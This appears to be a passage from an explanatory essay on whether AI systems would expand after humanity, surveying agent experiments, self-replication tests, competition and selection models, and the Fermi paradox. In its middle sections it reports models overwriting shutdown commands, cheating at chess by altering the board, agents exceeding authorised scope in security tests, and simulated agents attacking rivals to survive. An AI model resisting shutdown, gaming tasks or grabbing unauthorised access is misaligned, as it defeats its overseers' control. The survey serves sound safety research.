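A careful AI would have no reason to kill people it still needed, because, as Cotra points out, it wouldn't survive without them. But it might kill them anyway if it misjudged its own abilities or had a goal that didn't require it to survive, or it might outlive people who had died in a plague. It might also rule over people who still did the physical work, and how much they could do would then limit its growth.

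Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee trace much of this disagreement to robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because their minds aren't good enough, so progress in AI could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors, moves very precisely and heals after a cut. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week for repairs isn't worth buying.

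Lee also gives an example of how slowly machines can spread even after they work. Six years before the conversation, he saw small robots delivering lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. Cotra replies that if the world had robots as good as human bodies and production was doubling every year, one could extrapolate to the number that AIs would need. They disagree about whether that trend has begun.

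Another problem is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on these tasks because it would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. AIs might also skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

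Lee expects the last few tasks to be the hardest to automate because they are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He thinks an AI that ran everything else might still need tens of millions of workers, and Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on a similar number. If Lee is right about the dates, an AI that took power in the next decade would have to keep those people alive and working for many years, or its hardware would wear out.

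## What do present AI systems show about a drive to grow?

No existing AI can run the world without people, so nobody can yet observe whether a successor AI would expand. Researchers can, however, leave an AI agent without a task and record what it does, or give it a goal and see whether it tries to survive or gather resources while pursuing it. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions.

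### Agents told to do what they want

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six leading models of the time three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which became the starting point of the next cycle. It could also store notes in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run programs or act on anything outside the experiment.

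None of the agents sat idle. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, studied ant colonies and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a "negative pheromone" to warn others away from bad paths. It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One of these agents predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it reread its notes first. In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. What the agents did depended heavily on the model: they took on projects in all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, and philosophised in all three with Claude Opus 4.1.

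The agents accumulated notes, from about six entries per run for Grok 4 to about 32 for Opus 4.1, and the pheromone algorithm was a small innovation. But no agent asked for greater capability, complained about its tools or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

The set-up explains some of this. The prompt described each agent as designed for continuous exploration, which was in effect an instruction to stay busy. It also stated that the agent would start again after every response, so the agent had little reason to protect itself. The agent had no way to obtain resources or run a copy of itself. The sample is also small. Even if the 18 runs were independent, a behaviour that occurs in 15% of such runs would have about a 5% chance of appearing in none of them. Three runs of the same model are probably less informative than one run each of three different models.

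### Agents that had to pay their way

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models far more freedom and made their survival depend on money. The team ran six agents for about 12 weeks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents had internet access and a lasting memory but no assigned task. Each call to the underlying model used up some of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

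This study organised each agent around its own survival, so it wasn't an exact replication of Szeider's. It tests how agents pursue survival once someone has given them that goal, not whether they would come to care about it unprompted.

No agent earned enough to keep itself going on its starting balance of $600, so the researchers began to pay an allowance of $15 a day. Around the 85th day, a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had written. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and the internet, where phone verification and other checks that a user is human shut out machines. They add that language models are much weaker at finding the problems they would need to solve to keep themselves running than at solving problems they are given.

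The agents spent much of their time on other things. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another turned artificial-life models into animations made of text characters. They also designed an "Escape Pod" scheme, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that the agent's host machine had died. This was the closest any of them came to replication, and it would replace a lost agent without increasing the total. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but people controlled the budgets and could stop any agent.

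The instructions had a large effect. The researchers built the agents on software whose default prompt included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April they removed this and told the agents that they were artificial life. Activity the agents started themselves then rose steeply. Other changes happened around the same time, and the agents could learn about the project's purpose from the internet, so the rise can't show how much of their behaviour would have appeared without encouragement.

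### Two copies in conversation

A simpler experiment connects two copies of a model and lets them talk. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes 200 such conversations. Each lasted 30 turns and began with an open invitation such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By the end, most had moved on to cosmic unity, elaborate thanks, Sanskrit, blank messages or emoji, with one transcript containing the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

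Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to fall into from many starting points. It said nobody had intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model did have a task or a role to play.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes Claude's drift towards spiritual language to feedback. A model may have a slight bias towards such language, too small to notice in one reply. But when it talks with a copy of itself, it builds each reply on text that already contains the same bias. If every turn increased the amount of spiritual language by 10%, 30 turns would increase it about 17-fold.

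The endless exchange of spirals between two copies resembles stagnation, but it may have occurred because the experimenters required each copy to keep replying, even when it had nothing left to say. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase began.

In a test from the same system card, Opus 4 chose between pairs of tasks, some of which were options to do nothing or stop. It preferred about 90% of the tasks with a positive or neutral expected effect to these options. It also slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones. So it was generally willing to do work it was offered, which is different from looking for more.

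Anthropic repeated the conversation experiment for its Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The endings had changed:

| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 57% |
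| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Anthropic reports that spiritual bliss disappeared entirely, starting with its 4.5 generation. However, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found it in four of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The others came from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. The conversations were longer than Anthropic's, with 30 turns for each speaker, but the four models settled into the state in the first half. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the paper's definition of bliss included a final phase of "symbolic compression", whereas Anthropic put exchanges of single emoji in a separate category. The opening prompts also differed.

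Many models therefore still drift towards repetition, but without the spiritual content. Anthropic observed a "lack of directedness" in all its models when they had no outside objective. Some pairs of models began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns.

Habits can also pass from one model to another. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate between Google's Gemini Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku over whether to ban mobile phones. Claude kept turning from phones to the conversation itself, asking whether the two had resolved anything, and Gemini eventually did the same. A mixed population of AIs could therefore still get stuck if one member's habit spread to the rest.

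Even a little outside input can keep a model busy for longer. When a person sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over, it invented serial stories with recurring characters and developed them for 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to emoji here too. Neither experiment gave the model anything to observe, build or improve, so the results are weak evidence of what it would do with a laboratory or a telescope.

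### Models with a goal

The argument for instrumental convergence is about agents with goals, so aimless conversations hardly test it. Experiments that assign a goal are more relevant, and they produce different behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is critical of much of this research, describes two well-known examples. In one, agents had to play chess against Stockfish, a far stronger program, and sometimes cheated by altering the board, especially when the instructions said that they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models learned partway through a series of maths problems that they would have to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

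Both results look like small versions of Omohundro's chess robot. But a model that has learned to finish whatever it starts might disable the shutdown command only because shutting down would keep it from the next problem, even if it had no drive to survive once the task was done. Experimenters could test this by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when staying on could no longer help with the task. Resistance then would be better evidence of a drive to survive for its own sake.

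Masumori and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that two of them ran in a simulated world where language-model agents needed energy to stay alive. When resources were scarce, some agents put their survival ahead of their assigned task and attacked competitors. This shows that language models can act this way under pressure. But the researchers had built a world in which agents could die and could gain from one another's losses, so the result doesn't show that the models would create such a contest where none existed.

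If goals lead to instrumental behaviour, we might expect more training towards a goal to produce more of it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people would prefer. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

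Every copy received the same 76 tasks, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning.

| Point in training | Answers judged instrumental | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
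| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. In a larger model from the same family, it started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%. Some of the tasks used openly harmful language, so Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording could explain the pattern and found that it explained little.

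The peak is less certain than the fall, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, little better than chance, but on 88% for the final model. The researchers also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which might have removed some later reasoning. As they point out, an instrumental answer doesn't prove that the model has an underlying goal.

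Even if the fall is real, it contradicts only a crude version of instrumental convergence, on which any training towards any goal makes a model seek power. The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded correct answers to separate problems, and extra computers or a longer life wouldn't have helped the model with any of them. A theorem-prover whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible over a million years would benefit from both, but nobody has trained a model on anything like that goal.

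### Ability to replicate, and inclination

An AI might not copy itself because it lacks either the ability or a reason to, and testing for one reveals little about the other. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured ability in a 2025 set of tests called RepliBench, which divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing them on new hardware and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

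Those models are old by now, and later ones may do much better. But the models were following instructions in these tests, so even a perfect score would show only that a model could replicate on request. To test whether a model is inclined to replicate, researchers would have to give it the means to copy itself without instructing it to do so. Szeider's agents lacked the means. The OpenLife agents had more of the means and a reason to survive, and they designed a way to replace a lost agent but not a way to increase their number.

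Some agents in 2026 took large steps that nobody had asked for. In several cybersecurity tests, agents went beyond their authorised scope while pursuing tasks people had given them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated one case in August and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes another case, in which a model completed a test and then published details of its success on obscure public websites. Anthropic interpreted this as an attempt by the model to demonstrate its success.

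These explanations concern the task and how it is assessed, not a wish to grow. That is some evidence against a hidden drive in agents to gain territory or copy themselves, though investigators have to infer motives from records of what agents wrote and did, which can mislead. The cases do support a different route to expansion, in which an agent acquires access it was never given because the access helps it score well. If the agent's goal were open-ended and no test ever finished, the same tendency could lead it to keep acquiring things.

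In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

### Models trained on their own output

A population of AIs could also lose the ability to grow while its members were still trying to. After humanity had gone, there would be no new human text, and the machines might learn much of what they knew from their own output. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. The models first lost rare features of the original text, and later generations produced repetitive or meaningless passages, a decline the researchers called model collapse.

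Chance alone can cause some of the loss. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses a certain idea, and each generation of models learns from a thousand sentences written by the previous one. The first sample has about a 37% chance of not including the idea. Once a generation loses the idea, later ones can't learn it from their predecessors. Common ideas last much longer, so rare ones tend to disappear first.

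Model collapse could be a serious danger to a successor AI that discarded its old data at each generation, but it is much easier to avoid if the AI keeps that data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the original data at every generation with adding each generation's output to it. Replacement led to collapse, while accumulation kept the errors within limits. A successor AI could preserve all the data humans have left it with very little effort.

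Besides using old data, an AI could protect itself by measuring the world with instruments and checking some of its own output. A theorem-prover, for example, can check its own proofs and train only on the correct ones, so it doesn't absorb its mistakes. But Alparslan and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can concentrate a model on solutions it could already produce. An AI that trained itself only in this way might become very reliable at familiar methods and stop finding new ones, so it would still need some reason or habit to try things that usually fail.

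### Whose behaviour is it?

In these experiments, people chose the training data, rewarded some answers over others, wrote the prompts and decided when to stop. Small changes to any of these can make a large difference. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations with itself, but in fewer than 5% of those with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than a year later. A tendency that can change this much between two versions is a poor basis for predicting the behaviour of a civilisation that might last a billion years.

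Training can also change some of a model's attitudes and leave others as they were. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire about the world that 5,171 adults had already answered. The models rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than people did, and came closest to people on whether it is abundant and worth exploring. The researchers also compared an early version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a version that had received further training. The further training had lowered the scores for goodness, safety and life, but not the score for whether the world is worth exploring. This might hint that language models absorb something like human curiosity from human writing, but the evidence is weak because a model can agree that the world is worth exploring without exploring it.

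The models' passivity without a task is also a poor guide to how a successor AI would behave, because a model is only one part of an agent. The OpenLife agents stayed active partly because ordinary software ran them on a schedule, supplied their memories and listed what they could do next. A successor AI built from similar models might keep working long after the last human had gone if it had a timer and a standing instruction, but without these it might do nothing, since nobody would be there to send the next message.

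The kind of AI directing the future would also depend on how it came to do so. If a plague had killed humanity, it could be any system still running, including one that only ever waited for instructions. An AI that had taken power from people would more probably be an agent that kept pursuing a goal without being asked, and we learn least about that kind of agent from experiments that don't assign a task.

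## Would competition favour the AIs that expand?

If many AIs shared the future, it might hardly matter that most were content to stop expanding. Suppose a million AIs start with equal holdings. One doubles its holdings every period by claiming unowned resources, while the others' holdings stay the same.

| Periods | Expander's holdings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
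| 20 | 1.05 million | 51% |
| 25 | 34 million | 97% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 99.9% |

The expander passes half of the total after 20 periods, although no AI has changed its goals or lost anything. Making expanders rarer delays this very little, since a starting share of one in a billion would add only ten periods. Someone who inspected a random piece of territory after 30 periods would almost certainly find that the expander controlled it, and might conclude that AIs naturally want to grow.

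But this argument is about who ends up with most of the territory, and it gives no reason to expect any particular AI to expand. If humanity had just one successor, picked at random from the same million, there would be a 999,999 in a million chance that it stood still, and no rival to overtake it if it did.

Competition would probably influence which AI succeeded people. An AI that took power from people would have come through contests between companies, between countries and finally between AIs, and each contest tends to remove competitors with little interest in getting ahead.

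### How the speed of light slows the race

Territory in space can't go on doubling at a steady rate, because the frontier can't move faster than light. The volume of a sphere whose surface moves outwards at a fixed speed grows with the cube of time. If stars were spread evenly, an AI that had been expanding for 1,000 years would need another 260 years to double its territory. After a million years, the next doubling would take 260,000 years, and the territory would be growing by only about 0.0003% a year. Growth inside the Milky Way would slow further once the frontier reached the top and bottom of the galaxy's disc, which is roughly a thousand light years thick and contains most of its stars. Territory would then grow only with the square of time.

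This delays the result but doesn't reverse it. There are about four stars in every thousand cubic light years near the Sun, so a frontier moving at half the speed of light would reach a million stars in roughly 800 years. If the contented AIs held one star each, the expander would by then hold as many stars as all of them combined.

The limit matters more when every AI is growing and they differ only in how fast. Bostrom worried in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution that agents that spent some of their resources on whatever makes life worthwhile would lose ground to agents that spent everything on growth, until only the second kind remained. These agents might be highly intelligent and well organised but have nothing in their lives that we would care about.

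Suppose one AI reinvests all of a 10% annual return, while another spends a tenth of its return on composing music and so grows by 9%. After 200 years, the first holds about six times as much as the second. But the second has still grown 30-million-fold, and neither can sustain its growth rate for many more centuries. Once both have used up nearby resources and depend on a moving frontier for new ones, the composer loses further ground only if its music slows down its probes.

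### What wins at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what competition would favour among colonists who had been spreading for a very long time. In his model, "seeds" travel to "oases", such as stars, where each colony grows for a while and then launches more seeds. Many seeds are destroyed on the way. The colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony acts on its own values. The first colonists to land at an empty oasis keep it.

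The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony has to spend when it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the flight.

If G were above 1 at the front, the colonists there would have more descendants than they needed to replace themselves, so some could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther without dying out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until G falls to 1, so at a stable front a colony that launches a thousand seeds will settle one new oasis on average.

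Toughness is also extremely valuable in the model. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, and a colony must launch a trillion seeds for one to arrive. Halving the risk per light year reduces the number needed to a million, and halving it again reduces it to a thousand. A colony would therefore benefit from using up to a million times the resources to build a seed that was twice as tough.

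*The Great Filter*, an essay on why we see no aliens, also predicts that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will become outnumbered. But the winners would hardly build a great civilisation. Hanson compares the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the front and ignore anything that took too long to yield a benefit, which might include most of a star's light. Because his model assumes fixed technology, these colonists would have no reason to innovate either. They would keep colonising, but much of the territory behind them might look as quiet as if its owners had stagnated.

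In an email exchange about the idea in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders. Each region would concentrate its resources there and might leave its interior alone. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to find out. His paper also allows for later waves of more patient colonists, who would use what the first wave had left. If a second wave set out from the same place at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half as much volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

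Hanson finds that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the front don't launch until growth at their present oasis has begun to slow, because until then they gain more by staying. He suggests that colonists with these preferences wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow. So an AI that wanted only territory might spend a long time at home first, which would make it harder to recognise early on as an expander.

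### What selection needs

This kind of selection can happen without space travel. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals must differ, later versions must tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. New AIs can meet the second condition without being exact copies, by imitating successful AIs or learning from the same data. A variant can also spread without wanting to, as Google's Chrome browser did when it displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

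Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. If offspring keep the trait exactly, the formula is

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is how much each individual multiplies, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely w and z go together. Let z be 1 for an AI that expands and 0 for one that doesn't, and suppose that in each period the expanders double in number while the number of others stays the same. If the expanders' share is p, it rises by p(1 − p)/(1 + p) in each period. A share of one in a million almost exactly doubles, and a share of one half rises to two-thirds. When p is 0 or 1, the share doesn't change, because all the AIs have the same trait.

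Hendrycks writes mainly about the near future, in which companies and armies choose which AIs to use. He expects an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one told "don't break the law", because the first has more options. He also points out that AI generations could pass in minutes, so a human lifetime might contain millions of them.

That selection may not tell us much about what happens after humans lose control. While people choose which AIs spread, they favour those that are useful to them or seem to be. Years of this could leave mostly obedient AIs with no tendency to act without a customer. Once the customers were gone, selection would start again from whatever variety was left, and it would favour different traits.

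For competition to produce lasting expansion, four things must hold:

| Condition | What it requires | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Some AIs are more inclined to grow than others | All are exact copies of one contented original |
| Inheritance | The colonies and copies of an expander tend to expand too | Goals change so much at each step that an expander's colonies are no keener than anyone else's |
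| Rivalry | AIs compete, and nobody can hold the expanders back | A single power, or a binding agreement, controls growth |
| Open frontier | There is something left to claim or capture | Every resource within reach has an owner able to defend it |

### Would there be enough variation?

Living things vary because copying genes produces errors, but an AI could copy itself far more accurately. If the only AIs were accurate copies of a contented AI, there would be no variation for selection to act on.

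The number of generations also matters. *Space races* points out that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so there are many generations and evolutionary pressure could have a lot of influence, whereas long-range colonisation has few generations. If each hop covered ten light years, crossing the Milky Way would take about 10,000 generations. If the chance of a change of goal were one in a million per generation, a colony at the far side would have about a 1% chance of having inherited one. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs only two or three generations, which would reduce the chance to about 0.0003%.

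However, selection needs only a few altered colonies. At the same error rate, settling a hundred billion stars would produce about 100,000 altered colonies. To expect fewer than one, the AI would have to keep the error rate below one in a hundred billion. That seems feasible for stored digits, but it may not be for a mind whose goals shift as it learns. Still, most altered colonies would find the stars around them already settled, so their changed goals might not spread.

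A contented AI makes few copies and so has few chances to produce an expander by mistake, but it must avoid that mistake for as long as it exists. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of releasing an offshoot that spread, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a billion years. It would then need to stop the offshoot early. The opposite mistake matters much less, because an expanding population that produces a few contented colonies leaves them behind.

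Competition might also work against accurate copying. An AI that didn't care what its successors wanted, as long as they were powerful, could skip the delay over alignment that Salib expects from a careful AI. It could try many designs and copy itself freely, and its descendants might be far ahead by the time the careful AI was ready. These descendants would have widely varying goals, but any that lost interest in growth would fall behind. Whether this happens depends on how much faster the careless AI can go. If checking a successor takes a week and designing one takes a year, the careful AI loses very little time.

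### Could one power end the competition?

The futurist Robert Bradbury proposed that advanced life naturally comes to prefer being invisible and not spreading. Hanson (2003) replied that Bradbury was projecting his own desires onto advanced life. He argued that without unified control over the universe, nothing can replace evolution in the long run, and evolution selects only for the preferences that leave the most progeny.

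This is a strong reply to the idea that every advanced mind would independently lose interest in growth, since one exception would disprove that idea. But a singleton could stop expanding without being outcompeted even if it didn't control the whole universe. It would only have to control everything that could reach it or outgrow it nearby, and cosmic expansion keeps that region finite.

Any coordination to control expansion would have to come early, though. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but nothing coordinates living things on a larger scale, which is why biologists can use competition to predict so much about life. A central power could ban colonies or supervise them before they set out. Once independent colonies had been leaving at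 close to the speed of light for a few centuries, it could no longer catch the first of them.

Competition might also arise within a singleton. If it consisted of billions of programs that shared computing time, those that were better at getting computing time would tend to spread. The singleton could suppress this by checking every program against an original, as it would to preserve its goals, but the checks would have to keep working for as long as the singleton lasted. Even if they failed, the singleton might not expand into space, because a program that is good at taking computing time from other programs would not necessarily try to reach other stars.

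The other possible rivals are civilisations that began elsewhere. If the successor AI from Earth were a singleton content not to expand, they could take most of the galaxy while it stagnated. Competition would then explain who came to own the galaxy, even though it had not made Earth's AI expand.

### Does competition ever favour restraint?

Some astronomers have used selection to argue for the opposite conclusion. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who wrote in 1984 that the great distances between stars would limit growth, and that only civilisations that replaced material growth with "non-material goals" would survive the resulting crisis. In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations don't last long after developing apocalyptic weapons, so the societies that live long enough to settle much of the galaxy are the least likely to be imperialist.

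As both arguments suggest, a reckless AI might well destroy itself with its own weapons, or with a successor it didn't understand. But to prevent expansion, such a filter would have to be almost perfect. If aggression destroyed all but one in a million aggressive AIs, the survivor would be in the same position as the lone expander, 20 doublings away from owning half of everything. Sagan and Newman recognised this difficulty, since they required peacefulness to apply "with very high precision" to every state and every individual.

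Their argument also depends on a link between wanting territory and wanting to fight. That link is plausible for neighbours on one planet, but weaker for an AI that sends probes to empty star systems, because it could expand for a very long time without needing its weapons.

### Expanding without loving expansion

Competition need not end with AIs that value expansion for its own sake. An AI that values something else can do whatever the expanders do for as long as the race lasts, then pursue its own goal. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano used this reasoning to argue that altruistic values would gain influence over time. Selfish and altruistic agents who care about the far future have the same instrumental reasons to survive and gather resources, so selection would favour patience and foresight more than selfishness.

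Such an AI might lose almost nothing by the delay. A probe must already carry a lot of information to navigate, mine and build, and instructions to start proving theorems once the race was over would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Random delays from dust and uneven gaps between stars would make a much bigger difference. Even this handicap would eventually matter in an infinite space, but the expansion of the universe ends the race long before then.

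Competition changes the order in which an AI like the theorem-prover does things more than it changes what the AI wants. The AI would expand as fast as it could until there was little left to claim, and then work on its proofs. It would have no reason to burn the last galaxies it reached as fuel, because there would be nothing beyond them worth racing for.

The reply applies only to AIs that can postpone their goals. An AI that wants other planets to remain undisturbed can't imitate the expanders now and pursue its goal later, because expanding would disturb those planets. An AI that discounts the future steeply, or is satisfied with one star, has little reason to compete. Competition would therefore reduce the share held by precisely the AIs whose goals would let them stop growing.

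*Should we expect the future to be good* challenges each of Christiano's premises. It also recasts his altruists as "longtermists", because his claim is much less plausible if it is about altruism. The longtermist version also fits AIs better, since an AI could plan a billion years ahead without being altruistic. A reader of *Why might the future be good* pointed out that patient AIs would first have to avoid value drift and survive among short-sighted competitors. Christiano partly agreed, and said his argument was that values about the long term would dominate in the long term.

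The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also doubtful. He worries that good values may be inherently uncompetitive against "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake, even if people have solved the technical problem of alignment. Whether good values can compete depends largely on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that agents with one set of values can copy any strategy that works for agents with another. This assumption could fail if the winning strategy used up what the slower agent wanted to save. In Hanson's model, a colony at the front puts everything it has into the next launch, so an AI that saved even a small part of each star would fall behind.

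Who is right matters less for the question of growth, because AIs will expand in either case. If Christiano is right, these will be patient AIs with many different goals. If Carlsmith's fear comes true, they will be the locusts, and the others will lose out. The outcomes would differ once the frontier closes, because the patient AIs would turn to other things, while the locusts would have nothing else to do.

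### If defence is easier than conquest

A contented AI can keep its star forever if nobody can take it. Its share will shrink as other AIs grow, but that may not matter to an AI that cares only about its own garden or proofs. Hanson's model in effect assumes that holdings are safe, since the first to land keeps the oasis. Easy defence therefore doesn't stop the race for unclaimed stars, but it lets stagnant AIs survive in territory the racers pass by.

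Defence may have the advantage in interstellar war. An attacker has to carry its weapons across several light years and slow them down at the end, while the defender can use a whole star's energy and see much of the attack coming. A losing defender could also destroy its own resources, or quickly use them up on whatever it valued, so that the attacker gained nothing by winning.

A large AI could overcome a defender's advantage through size. If capturing a star system took ten times the defender's resources, an AI with a million systems could easily use the resources of ten to capture one. A small AI would be safe only if conquest used up more resources than the system was worth, and even then an attacker might accept the loss to remove a possible threat.

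If conquest were easy, even an AI that wanted very little would have to grow to keep what it had, or persuade a stronger AI to protect it. It would also have to start growing early. By the time the lone expander in the first example had passed half of the total, it would be a million times the size of each contented AI.

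## Does the absence of visible alien machines count against expansion?

Older machine civilisations could have begun such a race long before humans existed, yet astronomers have seen no sign of one. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were, and people now call the puzzle the Fermi paradox. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the Milky Way are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If civilisations often build AIs, and those AIs usually expand, alien machines should have reached the Solar System by now.

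One explanation for the absence of visible alien machines is that AIs rarely try to expand. But we would also see none if AIs always expanded and nobody else within reach had ever built one.

### What an empty sky rules out

Suppose N machine civilisations arose early enough and near enough for us to see them if they expanded, and each independently had a probability p of doing so. The chance that we would see none is

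(1 − p)ᴺ.

If there are 1,000 civilisations (N) and each has a 1% chance (p) of expanding visibly, the chance that we would see none is about 0.004%. If p is 0.1%, it is 37%. For small p, the result depends almost entirely on N times p, the number of visible expanders we should expect, so a million civilisations with a p of 0.0001% would also give a 37% chance. Seeing none is strong evidence that N and p aren't both large, but we can't tell from it which is small.

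| Civilisations that could have reached us | Largest p that leaves a 5% chance of seeing none | Share that must stay at home or out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

If many alien machines have existed, an explanation for their apparent absence based on what they want must apply to nearly all of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes the same point about the idea that civilisations destroy themselves. If only 99 per cent of them did so, the paradox would remain.

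### Perhaps nobody else is there

Sandberg and his co-authors think N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, could easily be zero. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates N by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, which can badly mislead them.

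Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If each factor is 0.1, the middle of its range, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

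The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues say that reasonable estimates of this rate span at least 200 orders of magnitude. When they include the uncertainties in the Drake equation, the mean is 27 million civilisations in our galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have detected no aliens, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

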